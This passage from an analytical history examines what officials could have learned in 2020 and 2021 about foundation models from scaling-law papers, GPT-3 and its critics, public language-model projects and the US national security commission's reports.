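Ganguli and colleagues raised a second problem, which is that nobody may think to test for an ability. A regulator reading a loss curve would have had no reason to check whether a language model could predict reoffending, or whether its errors differed by race. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether people arrested in Florida would reoffend, a task they chose partly because they thought nobody should use a language model for it. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial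 risk-scoring program. When the prompt included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants 2.21 times as often as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

A government planning around foundation models can reasonably expect next year's model to be better, but it can't list what that model will do, so it can't easily tell which of its laws will be relevant. It also can't be sure that a safety test on a small model applies to a large one.

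### Later findings, 2022 to 2026

No official could have known the results in this part in 2020, but they help in judging how good the 2020 papers were.

DeepMind researchers corrected the advice about data in March 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should multiply each by about 3.2. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers lower during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model. Measurements taken partway through a run, before the rate had come down, made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller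 than DeepMind's.

DeepMind tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Gopher used the same amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and only about one token for each. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a large range of tests. Someone who had relied on Kaplan's paper would therefore have been right that scale lowers loss, but wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training data. A government that had used parameter counts to decide which models to watch would have ranked Chinchilla well below GPT-3.

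The basic forecast of loss held up. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as highly accurate.

Researchers still disagree about whether abilities appear abruptly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the results of small models. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls this argument the "mirage hypothesis".

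Addition shows how this could work. Suppose that a sum has a three-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently. If it gets 20% of digits right, it gets the whole answer right less than 1% of the time. With 43% of digits right, that rises to 8%, and with 93%, to 80%. These whole-answer scores match those in the GPT-3 example, but single-digit accuracy improves much more gradually. Someone who had scored each digit separately might have foreseen the ability.

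This argument probably explains some of the jumps but doesn't seem to explain all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting values. Their results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure, so whether a particular model has an ability may depend partly on chance.

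One hypothesis would explain both the smooth loss and the jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes how a model may learn each small skill suddenly but at a different point, so that the sum of many skills looks smooth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

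Some of this dispute doesn't matter to a government. A clerk needs the whole sum to be right, so the score that rises abruptly is the one that matters for practical use. The score that rises gradually can give early warning, but only if someone has chosen the right thing to measure in advance.

Attempts to predict performance on particular tasks have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance jumped, got worse, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in how researchers set up a test could also change the pattern. They allowed that better methods might solve the problem, and there has been some progress since. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error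 of 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard formula. However, the method uses a model's accuracy earlier in training, which an outsider usually doesn't have. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when in a training run an ability would appear, with no false alarms in 18 runs designed so that it never would, but this method also requires being able to monitor the training.

In January 2020 OpenAI published a scaling-law paper that gave the parameters, data and compute behind its curves, so an official who found the paper then had figures that are often missing today. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 AI systems, found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026 in its sample.

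### What an official could have learned in 2020

The papers strongly supported the first half of the technical forecast, that larger language models would keep improving. This was only OpenAI's hypothesis until January 2020, when it gained a formula that had held over a huge range and a rough estimate of where that formula would fail. The evidence for the second half, that the models would do many tasks, still came mostly from GPT-2's weak results until GPT-3 appeared in May.

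The papers supported the policy forecast only indirectly. If the loss falls by only 3% for each doubling of compute, anyone who wants the best model has to spend many times more than the last developer did, which favours a few rich firms. An official could have worked this out from the exponents, but the papers gave no prices and didn't discuss markets. The same formulas could also have encouraged competitors. Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that scaling laws "de-risk" investment, because a company knows roughly what improvement its money will buy. About a year after GPT-3, companies in China, Israel, South Korea and elsewhere began announcing models of similar size. The cost was a bigger barrier for universities than for large firms.

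The papers had no bearing on the adoption forecast.

A non-specialist would probably not have found the January paper unaided. It was free and public, but OpenAI's web page for it, *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), presented it with the technical abstract, whose first sentence uses the term "cross-entropy loss". The announcement of GPT-2 a year earlier had been much easier to follow, with samples of the model's writing and a list of possible uses. The new paper was mostly about how to train models efficiently, and an official who did come across it could easily have read it that way.

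Any economist in a finance ministry would have recognised $\alpha_N$ as an elasticity, meaning that 1% more parameters reduces loss by about 0.076%. Officials would have found it harder to see why loss mattered outside a laboratory, and would have needed someone to explain that.

Governments could reach such people, in Britain through the AI Council and in Washington through Clark, whom Kaplan and colleagues thank for discussions and comments on drafts. Early in 2020, one of them could have given a government a good account of what had changed in language models in half an hour, but the government would have needed a reason to ask. The paper written for policymakers came out in February 2022, after most of the strategies had been published.

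## GPT-3 and the disagreement about it, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, four months after the scaling-law paper, and several researchers worked on both. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and called the largest GPT-3. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind, and its loss was very close to what the scaling law predicted. The new question was whether a larger model would also be better at picking up a task from its prompt, which GPT-2 had done badly.

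### Data and cost

OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It kept the pages that most resembled its better sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. It then added pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and the English Wikipedia. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI sampled the better sources more often, so the training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. About 93% of the words were English.

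Brown and colleagues did not say how much GPT-3 cost to train. The independent writer Gwern Branwen cites an estimate of about $5 million in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020. He puts the training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, twice that of AlphaGo Zero. Carey had estimated in 2018 that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, twice the estimate for GPT-3 despite using half the compute, so these cost figures are only good for orders of magnitude.

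Training GPT-3 was so expensive that OpenAI could not afford to repeat it after finding a mistake. The team had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some of them in. Instead of retraining the model, the team rescored it using only the questions they were sure were not in the training text. Most scores hardly changed, and the team put an asterisk on two that the mistake might have raised.

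### How GPT-3 learned from a prompt

Few-shot learning is easiest to understand from a prompt. This one is invented, but it follows one of the paper's tests, in which the researchers moved letters from the front of a word to the back:

```
getbud = budget
stermini = minister
surytrea =
```

GPT-3 should continue with "treasury". It is still only predicting the next token, but the text it predicts from now includes the two solved puzzles, and the most likely continuation of a list of solved puzzles is another solved puzzle. The examples have no effect once the user starts a new prompt. A prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

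With an instruction but no examples, GPT-3 solved 4% of these puzzles. It solved 22% with one example and 38% with 100. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

Brown and colleagues weren't sure whether GPT-3 really learned a new task from the prompt or only recognised one it had met in pretraining. They suspected that this varied by task, since the letter puzzles were probably new to it but it must have learned to translate during pretraining. The difference matters for predicting what such a model can do, because a model that only recognises tasks will fail at anything too unlike its training text. For an office with an ordinary task it matters less, because a clerk could now try the task with a dozen examples, where fine-tuning usually took thousands of labelled examples for each task.

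### Scores, fake news articles and failures

| Task | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Answer trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Translate French into English | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Translate English into French | 25.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 70.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
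| Answer a series of questions about a passage (CoQA) | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Answer factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Answer questions that need counting or sums (DROP) | 23.6 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

Higher scores are better in every row. Specialised systems still scored higher in five of the eight, and the researchers doubted that 35.0 was really the best result for translation from French. An official could fairly have concluded that GPT-3 was mediocre at translation and poor at reading comprehension, but could also have noticed that a single model had produced every score in the GPT-3 column without being trained for any of the tasks.

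The result that attracted most concern was that people could barely distinguish GPT-3's news articles from real ones. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site and had the models write an article of about 200 words for each. They put three real articles in the prompt first, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to treat a headline as a tweet and write replies to it. About 80 Americans per model judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model, 76% about the smallest GPT-3 model and 52% about the full one, when guessing would give 50%. For articles of about 500 words by the full model, accuracy was also 52%. Only 12% correctly identified the most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written.

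This was good evidence that GPT-3 could produce short texts that looked human, but weak evidence about whether anyone would use them to deceive. Brown and colleagues had monitored online forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation, and had found no successful use of language models since GPT-2. The threat analysts they consulted saw no change among state-backed groups either. The team expected interest in misuse to come once the models were more reliable.

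"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reported what GPT-3 did badly. The model's longer texts repeated and contradicted themselves. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For 83% of the 388 job titles tested, it was more likely to continue with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. It also associated Islam with terrorism more than it did other religions. The researchers expected that making models larger would eventually stop being enough. They suggested several remedies, including training on people's judgements of the output, which OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT.

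"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, contains an early version of the policy forecast in its discussion of energy. According to the paper, training was expensive, but the cost would be spread over all the purposes a model later served, and generating 100 pages of text used only a few cents' worth of electricity. In economic terms, this is a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost, a combination that tends to produce a few large suppliers.

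### From a paper to a product

The GPT-3 paper made little impression at first. Two years later, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many readers had scoffed at training a model a hundred times larger for moderately better scores.

Interest grew after 11 June 2020, when OpenAI opened its models to selected developers through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send in text and get text back. OpenAI (2020) contrasted the API with most AI systems, which serve one purpose, and invited developers to try it on "virtually any English language task". Vanian (2020) covered the launch for Fortune the same day in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*.

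OpenAI also gave three reasons for not publishing the model. It wanted to earn money for research, it could cut off customers who misused an API, and such models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could benefit from them directly. GPT-2 had been free to download, but from June 2020 the leading developer said publicly that it would run the model itself and everyone else would build on top of it.

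By July the first testers were posting what they had made with GPT-3. *Generation Text*, an item in an AI newsletter, lists business memos, blog posts, tweets and computer code. MIT Technology Review ran the headline *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Zimmermann collected responses from nine philosophers in *Philosophers On GPT-3*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the hype was "way too much". On 22 September OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, and that it had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API.

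OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps*, published on 25 March 2021, reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and together generated 4.5 billion words a day. One summarised customer complaints, another let a character in a virtual-reality film hold conversations, and a third answered questions using news archives. OpenAI noted that many of the developers had no background in AI or software engineering.

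These numbers support the policy forecast quite well, since hundreds of products already depended on one company's model. They are much weaker evidence for the adoption forecast, because OpenAI counted developers and words, which don't show how many members of the public used the products or whether they knew the products ran on its model.

Programmers were the first large profession to get their own tool based on a GPT model. On 29 June 2021 GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, opened a preview of Copilot, which suggests the next lines of a program as someone types. It ran on a version of Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. In July OpenAI researchers tested Codex on 164 short programming problems and ran each program to see whether it worked. Codex solved 29% on its first attempt and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex found a working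 program for about 70%. OpenAI offered Codex to outside developers in August.

Copilot was the clearest demonstration yet that a developer could adapt a pretrained model to skilled work. It also showed how short the supply chain could be, because OpenAI made the model and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, owned the site where programmers would use it.

### Gwern and the case for more scaling

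The experts who read this work disagreed about what it meant. Gwern made the fullest case that the trend would continue and that it mattered.

Gwern begins with what a model has to learn to keep lowering its loss. Early in training it learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words tend to appear together. Later, the remaining errors are rarer and subtler. A model may write that Janelle ate some ice cream "because he likes sweet things". Getting the pronoun right hardly changes the average loss, but readers would notice the mistake. The model then has to fix errors about who in a story is still alive, or what a freezer does to ice cream. Gwern argues that if the loss keeps falling at this stage, the model must be getting better at what people call reasoning and common sense, because nothing else is left to improve.

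The obvious objection is that this might need far more text or computing than anyone has. Gwern says the argument had never convinced him before GPT-3. It felt "too much like a magic trick", and he had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters. He changed his mind because GPT-3 was well past that size and the gains were still following the same curve.

He mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits, and the second uses natural logarithms. In the same unit as GPT-3's, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was about 25%. The correction strengthens his argument, because he projected that a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute would reduce the loss by another 28%, about as large a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that had just impressed people.

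Gwern estimated that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million, which he noted was cheap by the standards of government budgets. A government that agreed with him would have secured computing power, hired people who could train or at least test such models, and begun thinking about its dependence on a few suppliers. It would have risked fairly little if he was wrong. But Gwern did not expect governments to act, and scorned the idea that they would start such projects during a pandemic. He also doubted that Google or DeepMind would follow, and noted in late October 2020 that nobody had yet come close to matching GPT-3. It would be harsh to fault officials for not acting when even the most convinced observer thought a race unlikely.

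Gwern had no official standing, and his essay is long, sarcastic and full of jargon. More respectable sources carried a milder version of the same view. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of an expert discussion, reports that several participants expected much larger models to keep getting better at learning from a few examples. One compared the work to building a particle accelerator because it took so many people and specialities. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which also counted national strategies, described how GPT-3's average score on 42 tests rose with model size. An official who opened it in March 2021 to check their own country's entry could have read about GPT-3 there.

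Some people also tried to make numerical forecasts for the next few years. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper to project how larger ones would do on particular tests. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a draft essay on a forum, accepted the curves but predicted that although people would make wonderful things with larger models, the models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

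### Marcus and Davis on fluency without understanding

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, thought the excitement was misplaced. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague who had it ran their prompts. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports the results. In one story, a thirsty person accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers decides to go to court in a bathing suit, and the bailiff shows him in. Given a question about where some clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, GPT-3 generated "I have a lot of clothes."

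They argued that GPT-3 had learned how people use words in relation to other words, but nothing about what the words refer to. Phrases about being thirsty and drinking something odd are often followed by a death, so GPT-3 wrote that the person died.

Marcus and Davis also anticipated the reply that a better prompt would get a better answer. When they presented the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe. Supporters could say this proved that the model had the knowledge. Marcus and Davis answered that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work.

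I think both sides had a point, but they were making different forecasts. GPT-3 could get a question right in one wording and wrong in another, which made it too unreliable for someone deciding whether to use it that autumn. But to someone predicting the next model, a right answer in any wording suggested that the ability was partly there and that more training might make it dependable.

The article is weaker on whether language models were improving. Marcus and Davis wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit", but GPT-3 had about fourteen times as much data as GPT-2 and a hundred times as many parameters. They listed kinds of mistake that both models made, which doesn't show how often each made them, and a small set of hard questions can't measure progress. The failures could also disappear quickly. In March 2022, *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3*, a post on a Columbia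 University statistics blog, reported that a question which had earlier drawn nonsense now got the same sensible reply every time. The title seems to allude to a suspicion that OpenAI had repaired particular answers.

A government that followed Marcus and Davis would have kept GPT-3 away from medical advice and benefit claims, and would have tested any product built on it with many differently worded prompts before buying. This was good advice, but it left many uses open. Unreliable text is less of a problem when someone can easily check it, as a programmer does by running the code, and it is no problem for a spammer. Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 lacked understanding, but they allowed that commercial uses might emerge. An official who concluded that it wouldn't matter would have gone further than they did.

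### Bender, Gebru and the costs of size

The third group of critics reached the public through a dispute at Google. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, tweeted that Google had fired her over a research paper about large language models. According to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), search traffic for "large language models" went from zero to 100 the following week. That scale is relative, so it doesn't show how many people were searching, but few people can have been using the phrase before.

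In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues agreed with Marcus and Davis that language models do not understand language, but they were more worried about what happens when people believe the models do. They argued that readers automatically imagine a speaker with beliefs and intentions behind any fluent text, so readers supply the meaning themselves and then trust it.

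Much of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about training data. Bender and colleagues traced how each step in selecting text from the web narrows the range of people whose writing is included. OpenAI chose GPT-3's web pages partly by their similarity to pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Another large collection leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 "bad words", which removes pornography but also pages by gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves. Once a collection is too large for anyone to document, its users can't find out what is wrong with it. The paper recommends collecting only as much data as the developer has the budget to document.

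The evidence on environmental harm was less direct. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one project emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 5 tonnes a year for an average person. But that project was an automated search for a better translation model, so its emissions are a poor guide to those of a single training run. Their argument about fairness, which doesn't depend on the figure, is that the people most exposed to climate change, such as the residents of the Maldives, mostly speak languages for which nobody was building such models.

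A government that accepted this reading could have required developers to document their data and report their energy use, at least for systems it bought or funded. It could have paid for work on smaller models and neglected languages. Bender and colleagues also repeat an earlier call for governments to invest in shared computing, so that research would not depend on a few companies' budgets.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also forecast that models would keep growing for as long as size went with better performance. It listed the growth so far, from 340 million parameters for BERT to 1.6 trillion for Google's Switch-C. An official could therefore have rejected everything Gwern wrote about intelligence, accepted every criticism from Bender and Gebru, and still concluded that these models needed a policy. The experts' disagreement over whether the models understood language made it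 harder to know what they would become, but it did not justify leaving them out of a strategy.

### Publicly backed language models by the end of 2021

Some public institutions had already decided that they wanted a large language model of their own.

| Project | Public backing | Position at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao, China | The government-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Version 2.0 released in June, with 1.75 trillion parameters |
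| BigScience, France | 5 million processor hours on the Jean Zay supercomputer | Preparing; the main training run began in March 2022 |
| MarIA, Spain | National Library, Barcelona Supercomputing Center and a government programme for language technology | First models released, all under 1 billion parameters |
| GPT-SW3, Sweden | AI Sweden, the national AI centre, and the research institute RISE | In development; a model with 3.5 billion parameters followed in early 2022 |
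| OpenGPT-X, Germany | About €15 million from the federal economics ministry | Chosen for funding; work began in January 2022 |

Wu Dao was the largest by far. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* describes a team of more than 100 researchers from several universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led by the Tsinghua professor Jie Tang. The Beijing Academy presented the first version in March 2021 and the second on 1 June. Reports of the launch emphasised that Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. That comparison is misleading as a guide to training compute or quality, because Wu Dao used a "mixture of experts", a design in which only a small fraction of the parameters takes part in each calculation.

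The state's financial role is harder to establish. GovAI, a British research centre, calls the academy government-sponsored. TechRecipe, a South Korean technology site, reports in *Will Chinese AI pre-learning models outperform Google and Open AI models?* that the academy received 340 million yuan (about $50 million) in government funding for 2018 and 2019. TechRecipe has no special access to Chinese budgets. The money was for the whole academy and arrived before GPT-3 existed, so it shows that the Chinese government was backing AI research in general.

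BigScience began in early 2021, in conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and staff at two French public bodies. These were GENCI, the national agency for high-performance computing, and IDRIS, the centre that runs the Jean Zay supercomputer. BigScience's *Short history* records that the group applied in February for 5 million processor hours. That would keep 1,000 processors running continuously for about seven months. ActuIA, a French AI magazine, puts the request at a quarter of the machine's capacity.

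Hugging Face coordinated the project and did a significant part of the engineering, according to CNRS News, so the French state was supplying a machine to a privately led effort. The year-long workshop was meant to build a multilingual dataset in the open and then train a model on it, which is close to what Bender and colleagues had asked for. The main model did not exist at the end of 2021, as its training began on 11 March 2022, according to BigScience (2022). The result, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 languages, according to *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* from CNRS, the national research organisation. CNRS equates the training with 5 million hours of processing, but BigScience planned to use 416 processors for three or four months, which comes to at most 1.2 million processor-hours. The larger number probably includes the preparatory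 work.

The other three projects were smaller or later. Spain's National Library had spent a decade archiving Spanish websites, and the supercomputing centre in Barcelona trained MarIA on 570 gigabytes of cleaned text from that archive. OpenAI had kept the same amount of text from Common Crawl, but the MarIA models were hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3. The Swedish team trained its model on Berzelius, a university supercomputer that a private foundation had paid for. OpenGPT-X won its funding in a competition connected with Gaia-X, a European programme for cloud computing and data sharing.

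### Did states know, or only their specialists?

VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap*, written the week Wu Dao 2.0 launched, reports that Jack Clark used the term "model diffusion" for the spread of GPT-3-style models to state and private developers in several countries. The involvement of state developers does not necessarily mean that those states had foreseen such models.

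France got a large language model mainly because it had bought general-purpose computing and let researchers decide how to use it. That may be a better policy than trying to guess the right model, but it isn't foresight about foundation models. The Jean Zay supercomputer went into service in 2019 as a result of the AI for Humanity plan (CNRS, 2022), so the government had bought it before GPT-3 appeared and without any particular model in mind. More than 1,000 research projects have used it. Giving so much of it to one project was a bold decision, but the known participants in the early talks were computing specialists, who could agree to it without a minister having an opinion on language models. At a conference in November 2021, GENCI's *A new partition dedicated to AI for the Jean Zay supercomputer* (2021) announced more capacity for AI in general.

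Germany provides better evidence of knowledge inside a ministry. Someone there had to read a proposal for a large European language model, compare it with others and decide that it deserved millions of euros. Even so, the competition was about data infrastructure, and the project was one of several winners. China comes closest to a case in which the state as a whole knew. A government-sponsored academy built the model, and Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) presented it as a sign of the country's ambition to lead the world in AI. But the government could have welcomed the publicity from a record-breaking model without having a view on what the model was for.

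All five projects were based on the view that a country should have a language model, often so that its own language would not be left out. None required anyone to consider whether such models should have their own rules, or what would happen if most public services depended on one supplier. The projects therefore show that some public spending was in line with the technical forecast by 2021, but they show very little about the policy forecast.

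A drafter in 2019 might have had nobody to ask about language models except the companies that made them. That excuse is weaker from early 2021, when a French official could have asked the people who ran the government's own supercomputer.

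## What the US national security commission wrote in March 2021

American officials had less need to seek advice, because Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which included people from the companies developing AI. In the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress instructed NSCAI to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its security. The commission's job included forecasting. The *Preface* to its final report lists the subjects Congress wanted it to examine, and although most concern competition, research, staffing and ethics, the last is "the future evolution of AI".

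Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, was also a member, and Defense One (2021) quotes her calling the final report a "wake-up call". Other members included Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud-computing business, Andrew Moore of Google, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, which had licensed GPT-3 in September 2020. Commissioners could therefore ask colleagues about GPT-3's abilities. Some commissioners' employers also rented out computing power, so they stood to gain from parts of the commission's advice.

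The commission started work in the spring of 2019, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-2. It published interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and a full draft in January 2021. The commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). They had about two years, while governments usually take 8 to 10 months to draft a national strategy. Because the scaling laws and GPT-3 also appeared during those two years, few official bodies of the time were in a better position to foresee foundation models.

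### GPT-3 in the commission's reports

The commission noticed GPT-3 quickly. In the letter that opens NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020), Schmidt and his vice chairman, Robert Work, wrote that an AI text generator had just "produced paragraphs of prose as if written by a human". They didn't name it, but they almost certainly meant GPT-3. They gave it one sentence, in a list that also included brain implants, a "smart bullet" that shot down a cruise missile, and a program that beat an experienced pilot in a simulated dogfight. They concluded that steady research had turned into "a step function in AI capabilities".

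A step function stays flat, jumps, and then stays flat again, which reasonably describes what users saw when GPT-3 could suddenly add three-digit numbers. One step can't be used to predict when the next will come, but the loss curves that Kaplan and colleagues had published in January 2020 did at least show that the next model should predict text better.

The January draft was more specific. In a table of current uses of AI, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) says that language systems can answer questions, produce meaningful writing and turn verbal descriptions into computer code. The commission cited the GPT-3 paper and a news story about a developer whose app built websites from a description. So it knew that GPT-3 could write code about five months before GitHub opened its preview of Copilot. However, language was only one of six rows in the table, so a reader would have taken it for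 one speciality among several. The other rows were prediction, planning, simulation, the automation of office routines and computer vision, for which the example was a system that watches farm animals for signs of illness.

The commission returned to GPT-3 in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the final report's chapter on the state of the technology. "Forecasting the future of AI is difficult," it wrote. It added that five years earlier, few would have predicted systems that could write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". The note to that sentence cites the GPT-3 paper.

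The claim about the previous five years is fair, since nobody had published the transformer in early 2016. But GPT-3 is an odd example of unpredictability, because its loss was very close to what the scaling law predicted. The commission looked back to 2016 and concluded that forecasting AI was hard, but if it had looked at the papers of 2020 instead, it could have added that one part of forecasting, predicting a model's loss, had recently become easier.

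### Four limits, two of them in doubt

In the same chapter, just before the note on GPT-3, the commission listed four limits of machine learning as it then stood:

- Systems pick up biases from their training data and can amplify them.
- They have so many parameters that people struggle to interpret them.
- Developers train them for narrow tasks, and they don't generalise to related ones.
- They need large amounts of labelled data.

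GPT-3's associations between jobs and men were good evidence for the first limit, and its 175 billion parameters gave no reason to doubt the second. But GPT-3 cast doubt on the other two, because it had learned from unlabelled text and could attempt many different tasks without separate training for each. Even the title of the paper that the commission cited, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", conflicts with those two limits.

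The evidence was only grounds for doubt. Systems fine-tuned on labelled examples still beat GPT-3 on many tests, sometimes by a wide margin. The commission also counted a system as narrow if it failed when the data in use differed from its training data, and GPT-3 had not solved that problem. The note was also about "today's" machine learning, and its list was accurate for most of the systems agencies were using in 2021, which had probably learned one task from labelled examples.

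The commission's view was a poor guide to the next systems. A single exception can show that a limit isn't permanent, and the commission cited one in its own footnotes. By October 2023 the usual view had changed. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wrote that organisations without large datasets of their own could still use the general capabilities of foundation models (SCSP, 2023).

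### What the commission expected next

The commission thought the next decade of research would probably be about building existing knowledge into AI systems, finding new ways for them to learn, and making them more robust, general and trustworthy. It named five frontiers, which the January draft describes in more detail.

| Frontier | What the draft expected | What was already known about language models |
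|---|---|---|
| Human-AI teaming | Systems that summarise complex material and hold human-like conversations | GPT-2 could summarise crudely in 2019, and OpenAI had named dialogue agents as a likely product |
| New ways of learning | Less need for huge datasets, through hybrid methods and simulated data | GPT-3 needed few examples per task, but only after pretraining on a huge amount of text |
| Edge computing | Efficient chips that let phones and other devices run complex models themselves | GPT-3 ran on rented servers and was far too big for a phone |
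| Reasoning | Common sense, from organised stores of knowledge and better language understanding | GPT-3 had picked up some common sense from text, but unreliably |
| More general AI | Progress on all of the above, with breakthroughs "decades away" | One model could already attempt many language tasks |

The conversational systems in the first row are the commission's best forecast. They closely resemble ChatGPT, although the commission had in mind soldiers and analysts working with a machine and didn't connect the idea with GPT-3.

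Edge computing implied nearly the opposite of the policy forecast. If each device runs its own small model, no single supplier matters very much. GPT-3, by contrast, would have needed about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so its users had to rely on OpenAI's servers. The armed forces still had a good reason to want small models, since a drone may not have an internet connection in a war.

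A hybrid method combines learning from data with rules or facts people have written down. One of the draft's examples is a neural network that predicts lake temperatures with help from the known physics of water. For hybrid methods in general, the commission cited a paper Gary Marcus wrote in February 2020, three months before GPT-3 appeared. So the commission relied on the GPT-3 paper for what AI could do in 2021, and partly on Marcus for what would come next. For ways of learning from little labelled data, it cited a 2007 paper and a military research programme, though it could have cited the GPT-3 paper again.

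Betting on hybrid methods was reasonable, since experts disagreed and systems built on explicit rules are easier to check, which matters more in military uses than in everyday writing. But the commission used a single list to answer two separate questions: what the armed forces need from AI and what AI will be able to do next. None of the list's five frontiers was simply a larger language model, the advance OpenAI had been openly predicting since 2019.

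### Disinformation and the cost of computing

The commission also expected adversaries to use AI for propaganda. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, another chapter of its final report, warned that AI could produce "original text-based content" as well as fake images, audio and video. The commission expected campaigns to send a million people a million different messages, each based on what the sender knew about the recipient. This went further than the 2019 deepfake hearing, where members of Congress hardly discussed text.

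The remedies still suited fake video better than fake text. The commission asked for a round-the-clock operations centre to track foreign campaigns, more research on detecting fakes, and a task force on certifying where content comes from. The certification projects it described were for audio and video files, which can carry a hidden watermark, unlike a paragraph pasted into a social-media post.

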